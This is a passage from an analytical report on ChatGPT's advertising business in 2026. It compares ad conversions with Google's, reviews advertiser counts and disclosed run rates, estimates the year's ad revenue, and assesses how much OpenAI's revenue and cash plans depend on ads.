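| Share of visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per purchase | about $240 | about $210 |

*ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026) reports that ChatGPT ads earned less because fewer visitors bought anything. Of the advertisers studied, 82% recorded no purchases from ChatGPT ads at all. Buyers spent about the same amount whichever ad they came from.

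The largest account whose prices are public paid $1.72 per click. At that price, revenue of $0.89 per visit returns 52 cents for every dollar spent on advertising. Kaiser and Schulze calculate that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents to give the same return as Google search ads. At Similarweb's June click rate, that would be $1.30 per thousand impressions, far below even the $15 that Emarketer expects in 2030.

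The return per dollar is less certain than the revenue per visit, because it depends on one account's prices. Revenue per visit also leaves out people who saw an ad and bought later through another channel. The data end in August, when conversion bidding was still new. But the gap is so large that these problems probably explain only part of it.

The comparison isn't a controlled test of whether ads cause sales. Kaiser and Schulze did use a control group to study how ads affect the free visits shops get from ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced ads in nine countries between February and August, but not in the European Union. The researchers compared each group of countries with the EU. They also compared free visits from ChatGPT with free visits from Google at the same shops, so that a shop's good or bad weeks would cancel out. Free visits from ChatGPT fell by an estimated 6% to 8% after ads arrived.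 If some people click an ad instead of an ordinary link, advertisers are paying for visitors they used to get for free.

Before ads arrived, 2.21% of those free visitors bought something, six times the rate for people who clicked ads. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, an earlier study in *Marketing Science*, found that unpaid visits from ChatGPT brought in more revenue than visits from paid social media but less than visits from every other traditional channel. ChatGPT might therefore win budgets more easily from social media than from search, but only if its ads attract visitors more like the unpaid ones.

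Agencies have published smaller tests, mostly with poor results. Nicholas Verity of the agency Cleverly told MediaPost that a campaign got no conversions. He also said that OpenAI reported 57 clicks while Google Analytics recorded fewer than 20 visits. Workshop Digital's *ChatGPT Ads* describes a test with the agency's own money that produced about 700 clicks and no qualified leads. GrowthLine, another agency, paid $2,550 per lead, according to Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads*.

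Verity's result is almost no evidence about conversions, because even at the rate for Google search ads, about half of all campaigns with 57 clicks would produce no sale. Workshop Digital's result is more informative, because 700 clicks would produce about eight sales at Google's rate and two or three at ChatGPT's. The comparison is rough, since these rates are for shops and a business lead is a different kind of result. In Verity's case, the mismatch between clicks and visits matters more. An advertiser who pays for 57 clicks and gets 20 visits pays nearly three times the click price for each visit.

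Many of the favorable results come from companies that sell advertising or measurement. OpenAI's *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline* reports that Stream, a software company, earned about twice what it spent on ads over two months, with roughly $10,000 per test group. The figure comes from Stream's internal data, and OpenAI chooses which customers to feature. DoubleVerify, an ad measurement company that is developing a pilot with OpenAI, says Weight Watchers paid 15.3% less per action than a benchmark, but readers can't judge that result without knowing the benchmark. *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* (Rijo, 2026) questions whether such early results will come with disclosed methods.

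A few buyers have reported good results too. An agency told Digiday that one client's ChatGPT ads were about as efficient as Google ads on searches that don't name the advertiser. *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Natural Intelligence, which runs the comparison site BestMoney, gets more than 1% of its finance conversions from ChatGPT ads. The ads evidently work for some companies, but they still bring in only a small part of Natural Intelligence's business.

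SE Ranking's paid search specialist, Vadym Hryshchenko, wrote that its clicks were cheap but that the people most likely to buy its software often have ChatGPT subscriptions without ads, MediaPost reported. Better measurement wouldn't help the company reach those people with ChatGPT ads.

### A hundred thousand advertisers

The number of ChatGPT advertisers has grown very quickly, but published counts differ enormously. MediaPost's *The AI Advertising Tipping Point* (2026) and *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) report OpenAI's figures for late August and October. EMARKETER reports Sensor Tower's figures, and von Hoffman and Rijo's *Adthena* (2026) reports Adthena's counts.

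| Period in 2026 | OpenAI | Adthena | Sensor Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March and April | more than 600 | – | about 300 |
| June | "thousands" | 1,082 | – |
| July | – | 3,741 | more than 820 |
| August | more than 20,000 | 6,333 | – |
| September | – | 12,075 (in one week) | – |
| October 7 | 60,000 | – | – |
| October 21 | 100,000 | – | – |

Von Hoffman attributes the August and early October figures to New Street Research, which was probably repeating OpenAI's numbers.

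Tracking companies can count only the advertisers whose ads they happen to see, so they miss some of the buyers in OpenAI's complete count. Suppose a dry cleaner spends $10 a day on ads in a few ZIP codes. At $3 per click and a click rate of 0.5%, its ads appear fewer than 700 times a day, and a tracker is unlikely to see any of them. Large brands with national campaigns are much easier to spot. The gap between OpenAI's count and the trackers' is therefore consistent with most new advertisers being small.

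OpenAI executives told ad technology firms that one priority was small local businesses such as car washes and dry cleaners, The Information reported. M&C Saatchi Performance's *Testing ChatGPT Ads* mentions about 2,000 advertisers in a pilot run by Criteo, though OpenAI's advertiser total may already include them.

A large number of small advertisers doesn't necessarily bring in much money. If 100,000 car washes each spent $300 a month, OpenAI would earn $360 million a year, less than 1% of its 2030 target. Its average revenue per advertiser works out to about $167,000 a year at the March run rate and about $50,000 at the $1 billion rate at the end of August. At the $2 billion rate before the holidays, the average was $20,000 at most, since OpenAI had reached 100,000 advertisers by October.

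Average spending per advertiser normally falls when an ad seller opens to small businesses. But at $20,000 each, OpenAI would need five million advertisers to earn $100 billion. MediaPost calculates that OpenAI will pass one million advertisers in less than a year at the current rate, but this calculation assumes that two unusually fast weeks in October are typical.

The large brands may matter more for revenue. Sensor Tower's list of the ten biggest advertisers on ChatGPT in July included Booking Holdings, Expedia, Home Depot and Intuit, all of which can afford to spend far more there if the ads pay off.

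### Google's advantage

As Elliott argued, Google can sell ads beside AI answers to the advertisers it already has. A furniture shop that advertises on Google has already set a daily budget, written its ads and installed Google's tracking code, all of which work unchanged when its ad appears next to an AI Overview. To advertise in ChatGPT, the shop has to open another account, write context hints, install a second tracking pixel and decide where the money will come from.

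Google is also selling ads inside AI conversations. Digiday reported in the spring that Google had recently put more ads in AI Mode, and SE Ranking found ads there about as often as in ChatGPT. Emarketer expects ads in Google's Gemini app to begin in 2027.

Emarketer also expects Google to overtake OpenAI in AI search in 2027, according to MediaPost's *AI Generational Shift Gives Media Buyers New Demographics* (2026). Emarketer reasons that Google already dominates ordinary search and can make AI easier for people less comfortable with technology. If Google does overtake OpenAI, OpenAI will lose the audience advantage that helps it attract advertisers. Emarketer made both this forecast and the ad forecast, so one isn't independent support for the other.

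As a newcomer, OpenAI has no search ads to lose, so it can accept lower ad prices than Google would want. When Google moves a search from its ordinary results page to AI Mode, the new ads may replace ads it would have sold anyway.

### Whether ChatGPT reduces Google searches

Advertisers usually follow their customers, so OpenAI's case would be much stronger if people were using ChatGPT instead of Google. OpenAI says ChatGPT handles about 20% as many "search-like" queries as Google, which would be more than a trillion a year. Von Hoffman reports that SEOClarity, a search marketing company, puts the figure at 7.5%, or about 375 billion. Comscore data cited by Emarketer show that generative AI tools account for only 3.3% of the time Americans spend discovering things online.

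The estimates differ partly because queries and time are different measures, and partly because OpenAI hasn't explained what it counts as "search-like". More importantly, all three measure how much people use chatbots, not how many of the questions they ask chatbots would otherwise have gone to Google.

Similarweb found that 83% of the queries that trigger ads in ChatGPT would never trigger a keyword ad, according to PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* (2026). Part of the reason may be that people write differently to a chatbot. Someone who describes their foot problems to ChatGPT in three sentences might have typed "running shoes wide feet" into Google, where several shops would have bid for the click. The 83% figure may therefore overstate how far ChatGPT is creating new places to advertise rather than taking them from Google.

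Google's search revenue is still growing. It was roughly $224 billion in 2025, about 13% more than the $198 billion that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2024. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users by then but no ads, so the growth is better evidence that people still search on Google than that advertisers will keep their budgets there. Even the evidence about searching is limited, because Google can raise revenue by charging more per click even if people search less.

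Regular AI users search on Google more often than average, according to Elliott's survey evidence, but chatbots may still strongly influence what people buy. A person may get a recommendation from ChatGPT, search for the brand on Google and click the brand's ad there. Google then gets the credit for the sale. Hila Gil-Dotan, Natural Intelligence's marketing chief, thinks this happens often. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, also warned in November that companies sometimes record AI-influenced sales as search or direct traffic, Constantin reports.

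If so, using ChatGPT could increase searches for particular brands while reducing the exploratory searches that come before them. To test this, researchers would need to follow people before and after they start using ChatGPT and compare them with similar people who don't use it.

### Trial money and moved budgets

ChatGPT's ad revenue so far could come entirely from advertisers' trials. A run rate of $2 billion is about 0.7% of the $290 billion that advertisers spend on search worldwide. If every search advertiser used 1% of its budget to try ChatGPT, OpenAI would earn $2.9 billion a year without any of them making a lasting change. *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* (Southern, 2026) finds that neither revenue nor survey data show how much money has left search.

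Individual advertisers' accounts would better show whether they are moving their budgets to ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Ads Aren't Paid Search*, Osmundson (2026) advises companies to decide which budget will fund the ads, and what would count as success, before taking any money from search. A travel company that spent $1 million more on ChatGPT and $1 million less on Google two years in a row would have moved its budget. If the $1 million came from an innovation fund instead, the company could stop spending as soon as the fund ran out.

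If advertisers make a lasting move to ChatGPT, Google's ad revenue should grow more slowly in the industries that advertise most in ChatGPT than in those that hardly use it. Advertisers who joined in early 2026 should also be spending more in 2027, without credits, and OpenAI's revenue should depend less on finding new advertisers.

Regional lift tests could show sooner whether advertisers have a reason to move. By Kaiser and Schulze's figures, a shop would get as much from a dollar spent on ChatGPT ads as from a dollar spent on Google search ads only if the price of a ChatGPT click fell by about 85% or the revenue from each visit rose more than sixfold. A lower price would help advertisers but leave OpenAI with less revenue per click, so meeting its revenue target depends on making the visits more valuable.

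## What ChatGPT ads earned after the forecast

ChatGPT ads will probably earn about $0.8 billion worldwide in 2026. That is a third of OpenAI's $2.5 billion target and fairly close to the $0.96 billion that Emarketer expected all US chatbots to earn. ChatGPT ads were growing so fast in the fall that Emarketer's 2030 forecast is probably too low unless growth slows sharply and soon. OpenAI's 2030 target requires ad revenue to almost triple every year.

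OpenAI hasn't published its ad revenue for any month or quarter. It has disclosed only four annualized run rates.

### Four run rates

| When (2026) | Who gave it | Run rate | Period it extrapolates | Revenue per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | An OpenAI spokesperson | $100 million | Not stated | $0.27 million |
| August 31 | OpenAI and Dave Dugan | $1 billion | One month | $2.7 million |
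| Before the holiday season | Sarah Friar | $2 billion | Not stated | $5.5 million |
| November 30 (Cyber Monday) | Sarah Friar | $3 billion | One day | $8.2 million |

OpenAI reached the March figure before small businesses could buy ads online on their own. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads pilot hits $100M annualized run rate* (2026) reported on March 27 that OpenAI planned to open self-serve buying in April, but the company didn't open it until May.

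The $1 billion figure is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads business hits $1 billion run rate* (2026), which implies about $83 million a month. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* that neither OpenAI nor Dugan published a monthly amount. OpenAI said the ads reached the milestone less than 200 days after launch. August 31 was the 203rd day, so they must have passed it at least a few days before the announcement.

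Friar gave the two later figures at an Axios event in early December. According to iProUP's *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026), Friar said the $3 billion rate was based on a single day's sales and had risen from $2 billion in less than a month, which places the $2 billion rate in November.

An annual rate based on one day's revenue can change a great deal from one week to the next. ChatGPT ads earned $8.2 million on Cyber Monday, a rate of $3 billion a year, compared with $5.5 million a day earlier in the month. The $1 billion increase in the annual rate reflects only about $2.7 million in additional revenue on one of the busiest shopping days of the year. EconoTimes notes that nobody has yet verified whether the faster pace lasted.

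OpenAI may not calculate all its run rates in the same way. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company declined to say how it calculates its company-wide rate. If the $1 billion is based on a month and the $3 billion on a day, they don't show that the ad business tripled in three months. The $2 billion figure is better to compare with August, although its basis is unknown too.

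Some accounts also make the revenue sound more secure than it is. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the March figure "annual recurring revenue", and in August Dugan used "ARR", which usually stands for the same phrase. The term normally refers to revenue from subscriptions and contracts that renew, but advertisers can stop buying ChatGPT ads at any time.

### An estimate for 2026

Revenue for the year depends on how the run rate rose between the dates in the table. If it rose in a straight line from $100 million in late March to $1 billion on August 31, it averaged $550 million a year. Those 158 days are 43% of a year, so the ads would have earned about $238 million over that period. If the rate instead rose by the same percentage every day, it stayed low for longer and averaged $391 million, so the ads would have earned about $169 million.

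The second path is probably closer to what happened, because OpenAI had trouble placing ads until mid-April.

The next table applies the same method to the whole year. Its figures are calculated from the disclosed rates, independently of OpenAI and Emarketer, and assume that the ads reached the $2 billion rate on November 15.

| Period | Days | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 to March 26 | 45 | $6 million | $12 million |
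| March 26 to August 31 | 158 | $169 million | $238 million |
| August 31 to November 15 | 76 | $300 million | $312 million |
| November 15 to December 31 | 46 | $252 million | $358 million |
| Total | | $727 million | $920 million |

In the first period, the rate climbs steadily from zero in the low estimate and is $100 million from the first day in the high estimate. In the next two periods, it grows by a constant percentage in the low estimate and in a straight line in the high estimate. In the last period, the low estimate keeps the rate at $2 billion through December. In the high estimate, it rises to $3 billion by Cyber Monday and stays there through December, which is generous because few days of the year are as good for retailers as Cyber Monday.

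The range is therefore about $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion. Moving the assumed November date to the start of the month or to just before Thanksgiving changes either total by less than $40 million. In both estimates, about three quarters of the year's revenue comes after August.

Digiday estimated that OpenAI had earned about $330 million by the end of August, which is above the table's range of $175 million to $250 million for the same period. Digiday assumed a steady climb, but the climb has to start on January 1 to produce that total, more than five weeks before the first ad ran on February 9. Starting on February 9 lowers the estimate to about $280 million, and making the climb pass through the $100 million rate in March lowers it to about $245 million.

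AdClarity, which tracks digital ads, has a still lower estimate of $70.7 million in spending on ChatGPT ads in October, according to iProUP. The disclosed run rates imply about $130 million to $137 million for that month. iProUP cautions that AdClarity's figure doesn't represent OpenAI's worldwide revenue, and trackers also tend to miss small advertisers. If the figure were complete, ads would have been earning less in October than OpenAI reported in August, so AdClarity very likely missed a large part of the business.

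### The target and the forecast for 2026

OpenAI's $2.5 billion target is for money earned over the whole year, so a run rate of $3 billion doesn't mean that OpenAI met it early. ChatGPT ads earned nothing in January, and had earned at most about $12 million by late March and roughly half a billion dollars by mid-November. To meet the target, OpenAI would have needed about $2 billion more in the last six and a half weeks of the year, which is a run rate of $15 billion to $16 billion.

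The estimate of $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion is 63% to 71% below the target. This shortfall is large, but smaller than the 90% that TechSpot and Acceler8 mistakenly applied to 2026.

By August, it was clear that OpenAI would probably fall short. Digiday calculated that ads would have to earn an average of more than $541 million a month from September on and reach an annual run rate of about $12 billion by the end of the year. At the $2 billion rate, they were earning $167 million a month.

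Emarketer's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* (2026), published on September 1, was mixed on whether OpenAI would meet its 2026 target. Its headline said the new rate put the target "within closer reach", and the article suggested that holiday spending could help. But it also quoted Elliott, who said that although OpenAI had expanded its ad business "with amazing speed", meeting the target would be "all but impossible". The article describes the target as a goal to reach "by the end of 2026", which may explain the optimistic headline. The run rate could pass $2.5 billion in December even though the earlier months had brought in far too little for the year's revenue to reach that amount. Elliott made this distinction, and the later figures support his view.

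Two of the outside analysts who were optimistic before the launch also expected too much. Mahaney thought several billion dollars was reasonable for 2026, and Wright of Guideline expected at least $3 billion in the first year. Even if the first year runs until February 2027 and revenue stays at an annual rate of $3 billion through the winter, the ads would earn only about $1.2 billion in that year.

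Emarketer was much closer, though its forecast of $0.96 billion for US chatbots may turn out slightly high. If 80% of ChatGPT's ad revenue in 2026 comes from the United States, ChatGPT will earn about $0.6 billion to $0.7 billion there. Other chatbots would have to bring in the remaining $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion, at least four times the roughly $55 million that Emarketer's figures imply they earned in 2025. The comparison is inexact because Emarketer counts what advertisers spend, and OpenAI's revenue could be somewhat lower if its partners keep part of the money.

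### The growth each side needs

If OpenAI's ad revenue is $0.8 billion in 2026, as estimated, it would have to grow 125-fold to meet the company's 2030 target, rather than 40-fold as planned.

The annual total is a low starting point because most of it comes from the end of the year, so the next table also shows the growth needed from mid-November's $2 billion run rate to the middle of 2030. The last row scales Emarketer's US forecast up to a worldwide figure, using WPP Media's figure of 60% for the US share.

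| 2030 forecast | Yearly growth from $0.8 billion in 2026 | Yearly growth from the $2 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (OpenAI) | 234% | 194% |
| $25 billion (Mahaney) | 136% | 101% |
| $9 billion (Emarketer, scaled to the world) | 83% | 51% |

In August, Digiday calculated that OpenAI's ad revenue would have to grow 216% a year to go from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years. At that steady rate, revenue would be only about $3.2 billion in 2027. OpenAI plans for $11 billion that year, with growth slowing afterwards until revenue less than doubles in 2030. If OpenAI misses the 2027 target by a wide margin, it will have to grow faster in later years than it planned in order to reach $100 billion. Companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, so a large miss in 2027 would be hard to make up.

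If OpenAI starts 2027 at an annualized rate of $2 billion, it would have to double that rate about every three months to earn $11 billion that year. It has recently grown at least that fast. The rate doubled about every seven weeks between late March and the end of August, and the next doubling, to $2 billion, took two to three months. The target is therefore still possible, but growth can't slow much more over the whole of 2027.

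A slowdown will probably be hard to avoid, because OpenAI can make several of the changes that drove growth in 2026 only once. Rijo reports that ads ran in one country in early April and in 63 by September 24. iProUP puts the total at 89 markets by early December. (EconoTimes gives 89 for August, which is too early.) OpenAI also opened its ad tool to small businesses and began charging by the click. New markets usually take time to develop, so the recent launches could still add revenue in 2027, but few large countries are left to open.

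The holiday season also makes the trend harder to read. AdExchanger notes that a run rate isn't very helpful for a business with seasonal revenue, and retailers spend much less on ads in January than in November. A $2 billion run rate in late January would be better news for OpenAI than a $3 billion run rate on Cyber Monday.

### What the run rate implies for Emarketer's forecast

On September 1, Emarketer repeated its forecast of $5.41 billion for 2030. By then, ChatGPT ads were earning ten times the last rate OpenAI had disclosed before the forecast. Emarketer may have expected such growth, because its forecast for 2026 requires a steep rise during the year. Whether the 2030 forecast holds depends on how quickly growth slows after that.

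OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of ChatGPT's ad revenue comes from the United States, so the table shows how fast ChatGPT's US ad revenue would have to grow from mid-November to match Emarketer's forecast for several possible US shares of revenue. The last column assumes that ChatGPT takes 70% of the US market, in line with Criteo's traffic figure.

| US share of ChatGPT ad revenue | US part of the $2 billion rate | Yearly growth if ChatGPT earns all $5.41 billion | Yearly growth if it earns 70% |
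|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.8 billion | 69% | 53% |
| 60% | $1.2 billion | 51% | 37% |
| 80% | $1.6 billion | 40% | 27% |
| 100% | $2.0 billion | 32% | 19% |

All of these rates are far below the recent ones. If the US share is 60%, the worldwide run rate would need to reach $9 billion for the US part to match Emarketer's forecast for the entire market. If the run rate doubled every six months, half as fast as OpenAI needs for its 2027 target, it would reach $9 billion around the end of 2027, about two years earlier than Emarketer's forecast implies.

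OpenAI's targets and Emarketer's forecast therefore diverge well before 2030. If OpenAI met its $11 billion target for 2027 and at least half of that came from the United States, ChatGPT's US ad revenue that year would exceed what Emarketer expects from the whole US chatbot ad market in 2030.

A sharp slowdown is still quite possible, because much of the early money came from test budgets and the ads produced poor sales for most shops in Kaiser and Schulze's study. If advertisers finish their trials in 2027 and most then stop, US revenue could easily grow by less than 50% a year, or even fall. But Emarketer's forecast can now be right only if the slowdown comes early, probably within the next year.

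### Early Google and Facebook

ChatGPT ads reached a $1 billion pace in under 200 days, while Google's ad business took roughly four years, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did*. But a billion dollars was worth more in Google's early years, and ChatGPT started with a far larger audience.

John Battelle, a journalist who wrote a history of Google's rise, estimated in early September that ChatGPT ads would earn half a billion dollars in their first full year (*Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, 2026). Adjusted for inflation, Google earned $169 million in the first year after it launched AdWords, its ad-buying system, and Facebook earned $80 million in the first year after it began placing ads in its News Feed.

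The later run rates suggest that Battelle's estimate for ChatGPT was too low. At $0.8 billion, ChatGPT's first year would be nearly five times as large as Google's and ten times Facebook's. The Facebook ratio is doubtful because Battelle's $80 million probably covers 2006, when News Feed existed for only part of the year. Facebook's listing prospectus reports revenue of $153 million for 2007, News Feed's first full calendar year, before adjusting for inflation.

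Battelle then estimates that OpenAI would fall $67 billion short of its $100 billion target if ChatGPT ads grew as fast as Google's did in its first five years. OpenAI would earn $33 billion, which is 66 times Battelle's estimate for the first year and implies growth of about 185% a year. If revenue started at $0.8 billion instead, the same growth would produce about $53 billion in 2030.

Even at Google's early pace, then, OpenAI would earn only about half of its target. That would still be half of the $100 billion that WPP Media projects for all generative AI ads worldwide. Axios reports that much of that money is expected to go to OpenAI and Google, so a half share for OpenAI isn't absurd, but Google and everyone else would have to split the rest.

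Emarketer's forecast compares even less favorably with Google's growth. If ChatGPT earned all the money, its ad revenue would grow about 11-fold between 2026 and 2030 under the forecast, scaled to the whole world. Google's ad revenue grew 66-fold in four years.

Battelle gives a strong reason to expect ChatGPT's ad revenue to grow more slowly than Google's did. Companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets on digital ads in 2001 and about 6% in 2006. Google and Facebook grew as advertisers moved money from newspapers, television and other older media to digital ads. Digital ads now make up more than 70% of all ad spending, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple together receive 63% of digital spending. OpenAI has to win money from companies that have more data and experience and can improve their own ads in response.

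However, advertisers spend far more online now than they did in 2005, when the market was too small for Google to earn $50 billion from online ads, no matter how good its ads were. OpenAI could earn that much by taking about a sixth of what advertisers now spend on search. The market is therefore large enough for ChatGPT's ad revenue to grow as fast as Google's did, but its ads would have to work well enough to take budgets from Google itself.

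## How much of OpenAI's plan depends on advertising

Ads brought in about 4% of OpenAI's revenue in November, or $2 billion of roughly $50 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI has planned for that share to reach about a third by 2030. Missing the ad targets therefore costs the company little in 2026 and 2027, but by 2030 it could leave total revenue between a fifth and a third below plan.

### Ads as a share of planned revenue

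When The Information reported the ad targets in April, OpenAI was projecting total revenue of $284 billion for 2030, up from $13 billion in 2025. Ads would supply $102 billion, or 36%, of the 2030 total. By September OpenAI had raised its 2030 forecast to $350 billion, as 鲍 (2026) reports in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, citing a presentation seen by the *Financial Times*. Axios repeated the $100 billion ad target at the end of August, so it was probably still part of the plan. If so, ads would supply 29% of the higher total.

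OpenAI now reportedly expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*) and $105 billion in 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027*). The table compares the ad targets with these newer totals.

| Year | Ad target | Latest forecast of total revenue | Ads as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.4 billion | $35 billion | 7% |
| 2027 | $11 billion | $105 billion | 10% |
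| 2030 | $102 billion | $350 billion | 29% |

Ads will probably earn OpenAI about $0.8 billion in 2026, or 2% of its revenue. To meet its 2030 forecast, OpenAI needs $315 billion more revenue than in 2026, and almost a third of that increase would have to come from ads.

### What would remain if ads fell short

The next table shows what OpenAI's total revenue would be in 2030 if ads earned less than planned and everything else went to plan. The September column assumes the ad target hadn't changed.

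| Ad revenue in 2030 | Total, April plan | Total, September plan | Shortfall in total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $102 billion (OpenAI's target) | $284 billion | $350 billion | none |
| $25 billion (Mahaney of Evercore) | $207 billion | $273 billion | 27% or 22% |
| $9 billion (Emarketer, scaled to the world) | $191 billion | $257 billion | 33% or 27% |
| $5.41 billion (Emarketer, US only) | $187 billion | $253 billion | 34% or 28% |

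The last row is too pessimistic as a forecast because it assumes that ChatGPT earns nothing from ads outside the United States. But it hardly differs from the row above, because once ad revenue is far below $100 billion, the total changes little whether ads bring in $5 billion or $9 billion.

In practice the rest of the plan wouldn't stay fixed. If Google drew people away from ChatGPT, OpenAI would lose subscribers as well as ad views, and total revenue would be lower than the table shows. If ads earned little because many users had moved to ad-free subscriptions, total revenue would be higher than the table shows. OpenAI would also respond to weak ads, perhaps by giving free users fewer messages. That would reduce computing costs and persuade some people to subscribe, but others would leave.

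The table also treats all revenue as equally valuable. OpenAI pays to answer free users' questions whether or not an ad appears below the answer, so a shortfall in ad revenue would reduce its cash by most of that amount. To make up for each dollar of lost ad revenue, OpenAI would need more than a dollar of sales to software developers, because serving them requires additional computing.

### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

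OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in early October. News outlets had reported $70 billion in September, but Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the difference comes from accounting. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share as revenue, while its rival Anthropic can record the full amount a customer pays for an AI service through a cloud provider. OpenAI had given investors the higher figure so they could compare the two companies.

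According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini summarizes, the rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally. That implies OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. The *Journal*'s sources partly blamed a poor reception for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on November 17. They also said customers hadn't increased their spending, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

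OpenAI also undercharged most users for GPT-6.2 by mistake, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. After correcting the error, the company told subscribers they would reach their usage limits up to 40% faster, which may lead some to pay for more usage. OpenAI announced the correction eight days after the release, so the mistake can't explain two months without growth.

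Ads grew quickly during those two months but were too small to change the total much. If their run rate rose steadily from $1 billion at the end of August to $2 billion in mid-November, it grew by $0.6 billion to $0.7 billion after September. That increase is little more than 1% of OpenAI's revenue, and rounding the total to $50 billion could easily hide it.

The lack of growth is a bigger problem for 2027 than for 2026. OpenAI earned about $10 billion in the third quarter and expects nearly $13 billion in the fourth, 杨 reports. A steady rate of $50 billion a year produces $12.5 billion a quarter, so the $35 billion forecast for 2026 is still within reach. But to earn $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI would have to raise its annualized rate from $50 billion to about $160 billion during the year, even if the rate rose in a straight line. That increase is much larger than ads could provide, since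 the entire ad target for 2027 is $11 billion.

OpenAI is spending far more than it earns. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it had expected to use $25 billion in 2026. Ad revenue will probably miss its 2026 target by only $1.6 billion, so the shortfall can explain at most a small part of the extra $20 billion. 杨 attributes the heavy spending mainly to contracts for computing power and to hardware development, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device.

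OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic, as Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. OpenAI can sustain such losses for a while, since it had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. A source told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

OpenAI plans to spend much more on computing than it has in cash. In the September presentation, it expected to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure through 2030, slightly more than the $840 billion it expected in total revenue from 2026 to 2030. After all its costs, it expected to use $278 billion more cash than it brought in, down from an estimate of $305 billion in May. The September estimate may be out of date if it didn't include all of the recent increase in spending.

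### How weak ads would affect the need for cash

OpenAI's targets for 2028 to 2030 add up to $178 billion in ad revenue, or 93% of the five-year total. If OpenAI uses $85 billion in cash in 2026 and 2027, and its $278 billion forecast for cash use covers the same five years as the ad targets, it would use about $193 billion from 2028 to 2030. Without ad revenue or spending cuts, that amount would nearly double.

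In a less extreme case, ad revenue grows at a steady rate from $0.8 billion in 2026 to Mahaney's $25 billion in 2030. Ads would then earn about $43 billion over the five years instead of the planned $191.5 billion. If OpenAI changed nothing else, it would need another $149 billion, which would raise its five-year cash gap to about $427 billion. The extra $149 billion is more than the $122 billion OpenAI raised from investors in March 2026.

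OpenAI would very likely cut its spending before the gap grew that large. How much it could save depends on how easily it can reduce or delay its computing contracts. Earlier in 2026, it expected those contracts to cost about $750 billion through 2030. Its suppliers would bear some of the cost of any cuts. 鲍 notes that Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data center business depend on contracts with OpenAI for a considerable part of their expected revenue.

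OpenAI would also need investors to keep funding its losses, and they have become more hesitant. The company has been seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 36 times its expected 2026 revenue. According to Forlini, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete the round even after lowering the valuation and the amount it wanted to raise. A valuation that high relative to revenue depends on many years of growth, so doubts about ad revenue in 2030 could make it harder to raise money now.

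OpenAI had planned to go public in the fall of 2026 and filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June. It then postponed the listing, officially because of growing public concern about the risks of AI. Some investors attributed the delay to doubts that the market would put an acceptable value on a company that was still losing money. OpenAI now plans to go public in 2027.

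### Whether other revenue could replace ads

OpenAI's results for 2026 support the view that it can do without much ad revenue. Its $35 billion forecast is about 16% higher than an earlier one. The earlier forecast must have been about $30 billion, and it presumably included the $2.4 billion ad target. If ads earn $0.8 billion, the rest of the business will bring in about $6.4 billion more than planned, four times the $1.6 billion shortfall in ads. OpenAI also said that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter, and it is selling cybersecurity products.

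The higher September forecast for 2030 is also evidence, though weak, that other revenue could replace ads. If OpenAI met that forecast in everything except ads, and ads earned Mahaney's $25 billion, total revenue would be $273 billion. That is only 4% less than the $284 billion it projected in April with ads at their full target. The evidence is weak because the extra revenue is itself only a forecast, made just before revenue stopped growing.

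OpenAI's non-ad revenue would have to grow about 64% a year to go from $34 billion in 2026 to the $248 billion implied for 2030. If ad revenue stopped at $25 billion, non-ad revenue would have to grow about 76% a year to make up the difference. OpenAI grew faster than either rate in 2026, but it has reportedly already cut its prices sharply to compete with Anthropic and with cheaper models that customers can run themselves.

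Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was nearly $17 billion, about $7 billion more than OpenAI's. Part of that gap exists because the two companies account for partner sales differently. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's annualized revenue in September would have been 40% higher. The same increase would bring OpenAI's revenue for the quarter from $10 billion to roughly $14 billion, but OpenAI would still be behind Anthropic in the business it would need most if ads failed.

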